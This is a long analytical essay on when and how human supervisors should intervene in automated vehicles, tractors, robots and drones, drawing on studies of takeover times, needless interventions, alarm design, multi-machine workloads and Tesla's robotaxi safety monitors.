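The detailed evidence for this is one conversation among six people. Dekker and Woods report that other incidents in the series, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, confirmed that the choices depend on one another. But the display was static and there was no time limit, so we cannot tell from the study how long controllers would wait with real traffic. The participants had also only just learned the rules, and although Dekker and Woods claim that training and experience could never remove the dilemma, they did not test anyone with experience of the new system. In one situation, controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general which area to avoid than to direct each one, and thought that this would be enough. Such an instruction is broad but not very intrusive, so the double bind may be less severe in some situations than in others.

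### A worked example

Suppose a late tractor has a 10% chance of being in trouble. An accident would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and a stop made now always prevents it. If the supervisor waits, she will find out for certain whether the tractor is in trouble, but a stop will then have only a 40% chance of preventing the accident.

If she stops the tractor now, there is a 0.9 probability that the stop is needless, so the expected cost is 0.9 times the cost of a needless stop. If she waits, she loses the tractor only if it is in trouble (probability 0.1) and the late stop fails (probability 0.6). Losing it costs 1,000, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 60.

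| Price of a needless stop | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60 | Act |
| 200 | 180 | 60 | Wait |

The two choices cost the same when the price of a needless stop is about 67.

More generally, let *p* be the probability of trouble, *c* the cost of a needless stop, *L* the cost of an accident, and *s* the chance that a late stop works. Acting now is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*c* is less than *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than the decision threshold *c* / (*c* + (1 − *s*)*L*). The threshold is 1.6% when a needless stop costs 10 and 25% when it costs 200. A 10% chance of trouble therefore justifies stopping in the first case but not in the second.

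If a hundred such situations arise and the tractor is in trouble in ten of them, a supervisor who always waits rescues four tractors and loses six, at a cost of 6,000. A supervisor who always stops loses none, but her ninety needless stops, at 200 each, cost 18,000. Someone who investigated only the six accidents would see a supervisor who knew that something might be wrong, watched, and acted too late. A fully aware operator can therefore have a reason to wait, and an accident alone does not prove that she reasoned poorly.

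Some of the calculation's assumptions favor waiting. It assumes that the supervisor knows the numbers, although nobody can estimate the probability of a rare failure very well. It also assumes that waiting settles the question. If she is just as unsure after two more seconds, she has given up most of her chance of a rescue for nothing. The example omits the cost of stops that turn out to be necessary, but including it would not change either answer. It also omits who bears the cost of a stop, which may affect an operator more than the total does and is discussed below with costs and permission.

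The assumption that an early stop always works does not fit the air traffic controllers, whose early options might have failed. If a stop made now had only a 60% chance of working, acting would cost an extra 40 and would be the cheaper choice only if a needless stop cost less than about 22. The size of the accident matters even more. If people could die and we set the accident's cost at 1,000,000, the threshold for a stop that costs 200 falls to about 0.03%. Waiting would then be hard to defend while a stop made now would still work.

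### How long people actually wait

Supervisors may find it hard to learn a good threshold from experience, because when they intervene early they don't find out whether they needed to. If the supervisor stops the tractor eight metres from the ditch, nobody will know whether it would have turned. After talking to practitioners, Dekker and Woods suspect that this leads to a cycle. A close call makes people intervene earlier. Nothing then goes wrong, but they cannot tell whether their interventions were necessary, so they may go back to waiting longer until the next close call. Dekker and Woods did not measure this cycle, but it sounds plausible.

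A simulator can recover the lost evidence, because the same run can be played out with and without an intervention. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels (*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 2026). Without intervention, the robot eventually got stuck in three of the four runs, and in the other it went back into a tunnel it had already explored. Participants all watched the same recording of each run until they intervened, which they could do once per run by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what happened after each intervention and compared it with what the robot did when nobody intervened.

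The eleven novices intervened earlier than the eleven intermediate users and the five experts. The robot covered more ground with help from the intermediate users and experts than it did alone, but not significantly more with help from the novices. Some of the novices' interventions reduced the area it covered. Outside a simulator, the novices could not have found this out. Those who rated their confidence averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8.

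Operators may notice a problem and still wait because they know the robot can sometimes recover without help. One intermediate user said they gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. An expert who had intervened in another run said afterwards that the robot would probably have returned to the efficient route if they had waited longer.

Waiting is not necessarily the better choice in other settings, however. A robot stuck in a tunnel is mostly losing time, so a late rescue works nearly as well as an early one. If a late stop worked 95% of the time in the tractor example, the expected loss from waiting would be only 5 instead of 60. Participants could also intervene only once, which gave them a reason to wait. The experts did better partly because they sent the robot away from the place where it had failed. The differences between groups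 are also less certain than they look, since there were only five experts and the statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as independent.

A driver whose car is drifting off the road has less time to wait for evidence. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested twenty people in a driving simulator at Leeds. In every trial, the automated steering developed an error on a bend without warning, and participants could take over by pulling a lever behind the steering wheel. The car would leave the road in about two to nearly twenty seconds, depending on the size of the error.

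When the car drifted more slowly, drivers waited about 0.64 seconds longer for each extra second available and kept the other 0.36 as safety margin. According to the fitted model, a driver with three seconds available took over after about 1.6 seconds on average, and one with nine seconds after about 5.4. This behaviour falls between needing a fixed time to react, which would have left all the extra time as margin, and always waiting until the car was equally close to leaving the road, which would have used all of it.

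Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may add up the visual error over time and act when the total is large enough. A small error seen for a long time would then count as much as a large one seen briefly. People could apply such a decision threshold without estimating probabilities. But a slow drift is harder to notice, and the experiment recorded only the moment of takeover, so we cannot tell how much of the extra delay came after drivers noticed the drift.

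The results also suggest that a person's threshold varies from one response to the next. Variation within each person's responses accounted for about 61% of the spread that the model predicted, and differences between people for about 35%. Choosing naturally cautious supervisors would therefore leave most of the variation in place. These participants had little reason to hesitate, since the steering failed in every trial and taking over carried no penalty. In 2.5% of trials they took over before anything had gone wrong.

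To measure how long people wait after recognizing danger, a researcher needs to date the recognition separately from the takeover. Kang and Seo (2026) attempted this in *CUSP* with recordings of a small off-road robot, and they argue that people judge the driving unsafe some time before they take over. Three annotators watched the approach to each takeover and marked the first frame at which continuing would lead into the hazard, and Kang and Seo used the median of the three times. Their published results imply that in at least 22 of 142 test events, the takeover came more than 5.7 seconds after this point.

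The annotators knew that a takeover was coming and could rewind the video, so operators may not have seen the hazard for several seconds without acting, as this suggests. A slope that looks clearly dangerous on a second viewing may have been ambiguous to the operator at the time. Also, 81 of the 142 events came from drives in which a person was steering the robot remotely, so we can learn little from those 81 about supervising automation. Giving operators one button for "I am worried" and another for taking over would be more informative, although pressing the first might affect when they press the second.

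### Needless interventions

A supervisor with a low threshold will sometimes stop a machine that didn't need help. Bogg and Birrell (2026) of Coventry University examined when people make these *needless interventions* in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* Twenty-four participants watched simulated video from three, five, seven or nine driverless vehicles at once. They were supposed to hand any vehicle that seemed stuck to an imaginary colleague. Beside each video they could see how long the vehicle had been standing still and a short message giving the reason, such as congestion.

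Participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Stops for pedestrians on the road lasted about 12 seconds and accounted for 6% of them.

Bogg and Birrell attribute this to the mental tension of an unfinished task and to a general preference for doing something over doing nothing. They may be right, but they did not measure either tendency. A long stop is also evidence that something is wrong. Participants could not see inside the vehicles, so they could not tell whether passengers were still boarding. One explained that the stop seemed less likely to be deliberate as time passed without news, which is a sensible inference. Participants also lost nothing by handing a vehicle over, and the worked example implies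 that people should intervene readily when a needless intervention does little harm.

The experiment also tested a simple alert, a coloured border around the video that turned amber when a vehicle had been standing for ten seconds. Bogg and Birrell left the alert out of one vehicle's last stop in each trial, expecting people to miss more stuck vehicles without it. Participants instead intervened more often without the alert, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not.

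The instructions to participants probably explain this. Green meant the vehicle was moving, and amber meant it had stopped, probably temporarily. A stationary vehicle with a green border therefore looked as if its software had not registered the stop, which is a good reason to call someone. The amber border reassured people and discouraged necessary interventions as well as needless ones.

Software developers also interrupt the AI agents they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running code, interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also more often let it work without approving its actions. New users run about 20% of sessions entirely without manual approval, according to The Decoder's article on the same data, *AI agents are thriving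 in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

This may not contradict the tunnel experiment, where experienced people held back. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so a new user can prevent a mistake by withholding approval. A user who has turned off these approval requests has to interrupt instead. She has moved from level 5 to about level 7 on Sheridan's scale, and she may interrupt more often even if her decision threshold has not changed. The interruption rates also do not show how many interruptions were needless, or how long the user had watched a mistake develop. Anthropic describes interrupting as a way to give feedback, so many interruptions may have had nothing to do with a hazard.

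### Interfering with a recovery

In the tractor example, acting early wastes a trip to the field at worst, but an intervention can do more harm if the machine is already correcting the problem. Dekker and Woods describe a 1976 report on the steelmaker Hoogovens, where supervisors had recently begun to oversee automatic process control. They could see little of what the automation was doing, and the process was so complex that they often could not find the source of a fault. They were also unsure how a manual correction would interfere with the automatic one, so they frequently let anomalies escalate.

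The fear was reasonable, as the loss of a British military drone in 2018 shows. Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022), in *Maritime autonomous surface ships*, analysed the accident for lessons about controlling crewless ships from shore. The drone, a Watchkeeper, was landing in a crosswind at West Wales Airport. Its landing system did not detect contact with the ground, so it automatically aborted the landing to try again. By then the drone had drifted off the runway. The crew saw grass in the video and believed the drone had landed on it. One of the pilots ordered a manual abort, which had no effect because the automatic one was already under way, and then cut the engine. The drone fell from about 40 feet and glided across a road into a tree.

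Cutting the engine prevented the Watchkeeper drone from recovering on its own. The crew acted within seconds because they thought they knew what the automation was doing, whereas the steel supervisors at Hoogovens hesitated because they did not know. A display showed that the landing had been broken off, but the message was inconspicuous and the crew were watching video from a camera that now faced backwards. They knew from earlier trials that the engine had to be cut quickly after a landing on grass. Their decision made sense for a drone on the ground, so this was mainly a failure to understand the situation, and raising or lowering the threshold for stepping in would not have been the right remedy.

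The accident shows how much the harm from a needless intervention can vary. Stopping a drone's engine in flight does not put it in a safe state, so a needless engine cut means losing the whole aircraft. If the loss from a needless intervention in the worked example is 1,000, equal to the loss from the accident itself, the decision threshold rises to about 63%.

### Alarms, running reports and stop rules

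Dekker and Woods object to helping the supervisor with a computer alarm that sounds when a measurement passes a fixed value, because this only moves the decision threshold into the machine. If the threshold is high, the supervisor takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. If it is low, the alarm sounds before the evidence means much, and without taking into account what she knows about the circumstances. In both cases, all the work passes from the machine to the supervisor when the alarm sounds, so they never work on the problem together.

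The worked example shows why an alarm may have no single correct setting. An alarm that sounds at a 10% probability of trouble comes too late when a needless stop costs 10 and too early when it costs 200. Stopping the tractor may cost little on a quiet morning but a lot when the field has to be finished before it rains. An alarm that only estimates the probability of trouble cannot adjust for that difference.

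A better alarm can still detect more hazards for the same number of false alarms. Kang and Seo built one for their off-road robot. Twice a second, it uses the camera picture and the robot's planned path to score the risk that the driving will become unsafe within four seconds. It then keeps a running total:

*Cₜ* = max(0, *Cₜ₋₁* + *zₜ* − *k*)

Here *zₜ* measures how far the current score is above its normal level, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when *C* reaches a limit. One odd picture raises *C* only briefly, but a rise in the score that lasts several seconds pushes *C* over the limit. According to Mole and colleagues, drivers may accumulate visual error in a similar way.

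Kang and Seo set the limit from two minutes of normal driving at each site, aiming for at most ten false alarms per hour. The alarm caught 85 of the 142 events. It caught 53 when they applied a limit to each score separately instead of to a running total. The best of nine other methods caught 26. When they trained the alarm on the moment of takeover instead of the earlier moment that the annotators had marked, it caught only 34.

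Even the best version missed 57 of the 142 events, and the test drives were unusually hazardous, with all those events occurring in less than three and a half hours of otherwise normal driving. If the robot met only one hazard an hour, an alarm with the same detection rate would give about ten false alarms and 0.6 correct ones an hour, so only about one alarm in eighteen would be real. Supervisors might well learn to ignore it, but the study does not show whether they would, because nobody used the alarm while supervising the robot.

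Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that continuously reports how difficult its task is. The tractor could display how hard it has to steer to stay on course, so that its supervisor could see earlier that it was nearing its limits and look for the cause. If she could settle the question while a stop still had a 90% chance of working, the loss from waiting would be 10 instead of 60. She would lose one tractor in a hundred such situations instead of six, without becoming more cautious.

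Dekker and Woods did not test this proposal, but people seem to respond to a machine's reports about itself. Bogg and Birrell's participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle's message contained a request for help, and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment wanted the robot to request help explicitly. However, a request for help is more like an alarm than a running report, and relying on it is dangerous if the machine does not detect its own failure.

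Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is uncertain. That would help if the vehicle's software detects the uncertainty. But the cars on the Volvo track did not respond to the obstacle, and a car like that could keep confirming that everything was normal until it crashed. Reporting a physical quantity, such as steering effort, avoids relying on the machine's assessment of itself, but steering effort would look normal while the tractor drove straight towards the ditch.

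Supervisors can also agree beforehand on when to stop the machine. The farm could put a marker ten metres before the ditch and require a stop whenever the tractor passes it without turning. People with time to consider the consequences would set the rule, and the supervisor would only have to watch whether the tractor turns before the marker. She would not have to justify a stop that turned out to be needless.

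A stop rule has some of the same weaknesses as a fixed alarm. Dekker and Woods warn that predefined triggers can miss subtler ways that trouble builds up, and that it is much harder to write a rule about how well other people are handling a problem than about the distance between two aircraft. An operator also has to recognize when a rule applies. The Watchkeeper crew followed what they had learned about landings on grass, although the drone was in the air. Lynch and colleagues report that before the landing, the pilot in charge had told the other pilot there would be no intentional manual aborts. This may only have meant that they would not practise one, but the crew still attempted an abort when they thought they had an emergency.

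None of these studies compared supervisors who had agreed on a stop rule with supervisors who had not. The participant who gave the robot 10 to 20 seconds was following a personal rule of thumb. A shared rule would be worth testing, partly because it could help people learn from early interventions. If every supervisor stops the tractor at the same marker, the farm can recreate those approaches in a simulator, or in a field without a ditch, and count how often the tractor would have turned by itself. It can then move the marker closer to or further from the ditch. This is much harder when each supervisor uses her own threshold and changes it from day to day.

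## How much time is available and how much is needed

The farm's marker has to stand far enough from the ditch for the supervisor to respond and for the tractor to stop. How far that is depends on the *time budget*, which runs from the moment she could first see the hazard to the last moment at which an intervention still works. For a remote supervisor, the following delays have to fit into it:

picture delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + moving + command delay + machine's reaction ≤ time budget

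The machine's reaction time is the short delay before its brakes take hold. The sum excludes braking itself because the time budget ends at the point where braking has to begin. Adding up times from separate experiments can overstate the total because the steps can overlap.

Driving researchers use the same term for a slightly longer period. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, count the time budget up to the point where the automation reaches its limit, which may be the moment of collision. A published budget of seven seconds in this sense therefore includes the time the car needs to brake or swerve.

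### The Volvo obstacle in metres and seconds

The test car on the Volvo track drove at up to 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second. Suppose its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), here about 24 metres. At 70 km/h, the car would cover that distance in 1.2 seconds without braking, so the driver has to start braking at least 1.2 seconds before she would otherwise reach the obstacle.

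Pipkorn and colleagues report that drivers could first see the obstacle from 206 metres away, and that it came back into view at about 60 metres, when the lead car swerved aside. The last column of this table is for a hypothetical remote supervisor whose radio link adds a total of half a second for receiving the picture and sending back the command.

| The driver responds to | Distance | Time left before braking must begin | With half a second of link delay |
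|---|---|---|---|
| The first glimpse | 206 m | 9.4 s | 8.9 s |
| The lead car swerving aside | 60 m | 1.9 s | 1.4 s |

The link delay hardly matters to an operator who responds to the first glimpse, but it uses up more than a quarter of the time available to one who waits for the second view. It also makes the picture misleading, because if half of the delay occurs before the image reaches the screen, the car is five metres further on than it appears.

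Even 1.9 seconds is a slight overestimate of the time available. The lead car took about a second to get out of the way, so the obstacle was fully in view only about 2.5 seconds before impact, which left the driver 1.3 seconds before having to brake. On a wet road where the car could slow by only 5 metres per second each second, it would need 38 metres to stop, and a driver who started responding at 60 metres would have 1.1 seconds before having to brake.

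The longer budget also has a drawback. The lead car hid the obstacle again after about three seconds, so a driver who used this budget had to act from memory. Still, the median surprise reaction came more than six seconds before braking had to begin.

The deadline also depends on whether the driver brakes or swerves. Moving a car two metres sideways at a steady acceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to turn the wheel and for the car to respond. At 70 km/h, a driver can therefore still swerve when it is too late to stop. This fits the finding that about half of the high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle, even though they typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before it. At 130 km/h the difference is larger, because the driver must start braking 2.3 seconds before impact to stop in time, while the swerve still takes about 0.9 seconds.

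Braking too late to prevent an accident can still make it less severe. A driver going 70 km/h who brakes one second before she would reach an obstacle hits it at about 29 km/h. The time budget covers only the period in which she can still prevent the accident, and she has a little longer to reduce its severity.

### How long it takes to notice and decide

A remote supervisor with 1.9 seconds might not have time even to acknowledge a warning. In *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Manitoba, Ezeagba (2025) measured how fast 25 people acknowledged warnings in a stationary tractor cab. They searched the internet for answers to farming questions on one screen while a simulated crop sprayer worked on another screen below it. The sprayer developed errors at random intervals. Each error triggered a visual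 alert with either a sound or a vibration at the wrist, and participants pressed a button marked "Alert Perceived".

On average, participants moved their eyes to the lower screen after 0.4 to 0.5 seconds but took about 2.5 seconds to press the button, so most of the delay came after the first glance. A real intervention would probably take longer, because participants did not have to work out what was wrong or choose what to do. However, they had little reason to hurry, since pressing the button did not prevent any harm.

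The kind of warning hardly mattered. The average response was about 0.03 seconds faster with vibration than with sound. Ezeagba found this advantage statistically significant only in a quiet cab, and in a later experiment in the same thesis, people without farming experience responded faster with sound.

In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) studied the decision separately from the movement. Thirty-two students in Delft watched animated clips from the driver's seat of an automated car on a three-lane motorway. The hazard clips lasted one to nine seconds. In these clips, the car ahead braked to a standstill, and in most of them other cars blocked the lane on one or both sides. After each clip, participants had five seconds to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking only, and leaving the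 automation in control.

Participants seldom failed to see that they had to act. They said there was no need to take over in only 18 of 498 answers to hazard clips. They chose the wrong manoeuvre in 92, mostly by braking when they could have avoided the crash by swerving. With clips of three to nine seconds, they made the correct decision 75 to 80% of the time, and the longer clips helped little. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants could tell only near the end of a clip which lanes the other cars would block. If so, a hazard may come into view well before the supervisor can see which intervention will work, and the seconds in between do little to help her choose.

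After each clip, participants also rebuilt the scene from above by placing cars around their own. Those who remembered the cars' relative speeds better made noticeably better decisions, but those who better remembered the number and positions of the cars did not. Even when participants correctly swerved right, they left out the car blocking the left lane 31% of the time. An earlier study by the same group found that people need about seven seconds to learn how many cars surround them and where, and up to twenty to learn their relative speeds as well. People can often choose well with a much less complete picture, so not every time budget should include those seven or twenty seconds.

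However, the clips made deciding look faster than it would be on a road. Participants took about two seconds to answer after the clip had ended, while the scene stood still. At 100 km/h, their car would have covered 57 metres in that time. The stationary car was only about 20 metres away, so many of the correct decisions would have come after the crash.

Supervisors who have just looked away from a machine also need some of the available time to work out what is happening. Vlakveld, Vissers and colleagues (2015), in *An empirical exploration of the impact of transition of control*, showed drivers animated traffic scenes and interrupted some of them for five seconds with words to read aloud. When the traffic reappeared two seconds before a hazard might develop, drivers looked at fewer of the potential hazards than they did without an interruption. When it reappeared four or six seconds before,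 they showed no such difference. Vlakveld and colleagues warn that these durations do not apply to real traffic, and Lu and colleagues cite another study in which drivers with four seconds' notice still detected hazards less often than those with eight or twelve.

### Takeover times in cars

Most of the evidence on how fast people respond comes from experiments in which an automated car signals the driver to take over. These experiments usually measure *takeover time*, the time from the signal (or the start of a critical event) until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators.

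The literature they describe contains very different averages. In one experiment people took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. In another, where a countdown gave them a minute, they took 19.8 seconds. The second group could surely have been quicker, but they had no need to be. Zhang and colleagues accordingly distinguish a driver's ability to take over from her motivation, and found shorter times in more urgent situations. They also quote these averages from an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton:

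| Time budget | Average takeover time | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

People with more time used more of it but also had more left over. An average takeover time therefore measures how people used the time they had, not a fixed amount that a supervisor needs.

The average takeover times probably underestimate how long a supervisor needs when she has to find the hazard herself. Drivers took over faster when a sound or vibration alerted them than when they got only a visual request or no request. A review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, links takeover alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times. Zhang and colleagues also found that people were faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment, but a supervisor's first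 emergency may come after months without incident.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), another systematic review, explains that the factors that affect takeover time are so closely connected that it is difficult to isolate them or compare their effects across studies. Adding or subtracting the published effect of each factor is therefore an unreliable way to correct for such differences. A designer who wants to know how long supervisors take with a particular machine will have to measure it with that machine.

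The danger may also keep growing after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, gathered 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from driver assistance on ordinary roads. In 2,031 of the cases they examined more closely, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

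Taking over did not necessarily make things worse, since a car needs time to slow down whoever is driving it. But an experiment that measures only up to the first touch of the pedal leaves out that time. The recordings do not give a complete response time either, because nobody knows when these drivers first noticed that they were getting too close.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a hazard leaves four seconds to respond. In one group of ten supervisors, everyone responds in 3.5 seconds. In another group of ten, nine respond in two seconds and one takes ten. The second group has the faster average response, 2.8 seconds, but it is the only one with an accident, because one supervisor responds too late.

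Real response times look more like those of the second group, with most people fairly quick and a few very slow. In the studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher than the median, because slow responses pull up the mean. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for data with a few large values, with this 12% gap and the table's average of 3.04 seconds, about 2.4% of responses would be too late when seven seconds are available, and about 10% when five are.

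If people need three seconds on average to respond and a system gives them seven, about one response in forty would come too late. This is a rough estimate because it depends on the distribution of response times far from the average, where there is little data. If the average rose to four seconds and the distribution kept its shape, the share of late responses would more than triple, to 8%. Zhang and colleagues did find that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread.

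Some people never respond, so they have no response time to include in the average. Pipkorn and colleagues kept such drivers in their data by recording the time they reached the obstacle as their steering time. Leaving them out would have made the trusting group seem quicker than it was. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), by Martens and Zhang, who also worked on the meta-analysis, points out that individual drivers could have been much slower than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Removing outliers may be reasonable when comparing two kinds of warning, but not when estimating how often an intervention will fail.

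People have more time on ships, but the same problem arises. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 ship's captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. A captain called this way must take over a ship that has been running without her, much as she might with an autonomous ship. The captains said that in an emergency they took 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation. In the most stressful case they remembered, they had an average of 8.1 minutes available and used 3.1.

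Some captains estimated that they would need up to ten minutes in an emergency, which is more than the average time available. Nine estimated five minutes, in which a ship travelling at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. More experienced captains did not report being faster. Determining how often captains respond too late would require comparing the time each of them took with the time available in the same emergency.

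These figures come from memory, so they may be inaccurate. They also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator in a shore control room would not have to make. But a shore operator may have nobody to explain the problem. For the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 said the same about the bridge's alarms and messages.

### One supervisor and several machines

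A supervisor who watches several machines may be busy with one when a hazard appears at another. If two tractors need attention at the same moment and each takes 30 seconds to deal with, the second has to wait 30 seconds before she begins to work out what is wrong with it.

Suppose each machine needs help once every ten minutes on average, at random times, and each case occupies the operator for about 30 seconds, sometimes much less and sometimes much more. If she is busy for a fraction *ρ* of her time, the simplest model in queueing theory gives an average wait of 30 × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) seconds.

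| Machines | Share of time she is busy | Average wait | Requests that wait more than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 7.5 s | 15% |
| 10 | 50% | 30 s | 42% |
| 16 | 80% | 2 min | 75% |
| 18 | 90% | 4.5 min | 87% |

Going from ten machines to sixteen adds 60% to the operator's work but quadruples the average wait. The model somewhat overstates the longest waits because it allows a machine already waiting for help to request it again. The average is misleading here too, because with four machines it is only 7.5 seconds, but about one request in seven waits more than ten seconds.

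The 30 seconds have to include the time she needs to understand each new situation. *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* (Scholtz, 2004), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used data from an evaluation of partly autonomous ground vehicles to estimate how long interventions took and how long an operator needed to acquire situation awareness. Scholtz concluded that one operator could feasibly control two such robots, both in dry open country and in woodland. An operator could also do another job while controlling one robot, but keeping her informed about the robot would then be a problem.

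A small increase in the time per case makes a large difference. If the supervisor of ten machines needs ten extra seconds to understand the situation each time, she is busy two thirds of the time instead of half, and the average wait rises from 30 seconds to 80. This may help explain a figure as low as two robots per operator when the table goes up to eighteen.

The model also assumes that machines get into trouble independently, which is often untrue. Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights in part of a city, and ten driverless cars stop and need help from the same supervisor at once. If each takes 30 seconds, the last one waits four and a half minutes. On an ordinary day she would be idle half the time, so a planner who looked only at averages would see no need for a second supervisor.

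A car that has stopped in a safe place can wait four and a half minutes for help, though this may annoy the drivers behind it, but a car approaching an obstacle at 70 km/h has at most 9.4 seconds. Supervisors can safely divide their attention between several machines only if each machine can reach a safe state without help, or its hazards develop slowly enough that it can wait until a supervisor is free.

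### The price of an earlier warning

If supervisors cannot respond faster, the machine could warn them sooner. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, tested this in the same situation as the earlier Volvo experiments, with a balloon car as the obstacle. They told 33 drivers they could read or use a phone while the car drove itself, but had to take over on request. The request came 18 seconds before the obstacle for 16 of them and nine seconds before it for the other 17. Another 15 drivers steered for themselves with adaptive cruise control and received no request.

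All 48 drivers avoided the obstacle. Drivers who got the early request took about as long as the others to look up, take hold of the wheel and switch off the automation, but they began to brake earlier, sometimes while the lead car still hid the obstacle. Braking early gives a driver more time to respond. If she has slowed from 70 to 50 km/h by the time the obstacle appears at 60 metres, she has about 3.5 seconds before she must start braking to stop in time, compared with 1.9 seconds at 70 km/h.

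The extra time is probably not the only reason nobody crashed, because the request also made it clear who was driving. Drivers had to press two buttons to switch off the automation, and a voice then told them to drive. None of the drivers with cruise control crashed either. They had no advance warning, but they were steering and knew that avoiding obstacles was up to them. The groups were also small. With no crashes among 33 drivers, the true crash rate after a request could still be as high as 9%.

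To decide when a system should issue a request, its designer has to assume how long people will take to respond. Pipkorn and colleagues knew from an earlier study that drivers needed up to six seconds to switch off a similar system, so they issued the later request six seconds before the lead car revealed the obstacle. Using the longest time is better than using an average, although some drivers on the road may be slower than any in the experiment. Airliner collision-avoidance equipment, which tells pilots to climb or descend, depends on a similar assumption. If pilots respond later than its designers expected, a command can come too late even though the equipment is working properly.

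The researchers could issue a request 18 seconds ahead because they knew where the obstacle was. A machine on a real road or field usually has to predict hazards, and the earlier it does so, the more often it will be wrong. Suppose the tractor travels at two metres per second and begins its turn an average of 20 metres before the ditch, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of two metres. An alarm that sounds if the turn hasn't begun by 16 metres leaves eight seconds before the tractor reaches the ditch, and is needless on 2.3% of rows. Moving the alarm to 18 metres adds one second but raises the false alarm rate to 16%, or about 27 more false alarms over a day of 200 rows.

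Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how slow the slowest responses are and what happens after a false alarm. If the supervisor has to stop the tractor each time, she will probably want the alarm moved back. The tractor could instead slow to one metre per second whenever the alarm sounds at 18 metres. She would then have 18 seconds to see whether it turns, and a false alarm would delay ploughing by only a few seconds.

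## Whether the operator has a control that works

Eighteen seconds do not help the tractor's supervisor if she cannot stop the tractor. A control works for her only if she can reach it, she knows how to use it, it affects the machine enough, and using it leads to a safe state.

Any of these conditions can fail on the farm. The stop button may be in the tractor's cab while the supervisor is in the office. A software update may have put the plough-lift button where the stop button used to be. The brakes may be too weak for a wet slope. Or the tractor may stop when she wants it to, but on a railway crossing. An investigator who knows only that the supervisor had a stop button can't rule out any of these failures.

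### Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat

When Tesla began offering rides in self-driving cars in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat of each car. According to the news site Electrek, the monitors had buttons to stop the car or make it pull over. The steering wheel and pedals were in front of the empty driver's seat.

The buttons were sometimes enough. Futurism describes a ride in which a delivery truck was reversing into the spot that the robotaxi was turning into. The monitor tapped "Stop in Lane" on the touchscreen, and the car stopped in time. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes another ride, in which the car could not complete a left turn into a parking lot. The monitor had to get out in the middle of the road, in light traffic, move to the driver's seat and make the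 turn by hand.

A monitor with only a stop button is at a greater disadvantage at high speed, when a driver with a steering wheel can still swerve after it is too late to stop, as the Volvo figures showed. By the same figures, a car at 40 km/h needs about 8 metres to stop and 10 metres to swerve two metres sideways, so at that speed the stop button is at least as good as the wheel for avoiding an obstacle ahead. At any speed, a stop button is of little help against a truck approaching from the side or from behind.

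Tesla seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Electrek reported that Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat when the service expanded to highways on 1 September 2025. But in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, which covers crashes up to November, Jacobs still described them as sitting in the passenger seat. Both accounts may be right if the monitors sat in the driver's seat only on highway trips.

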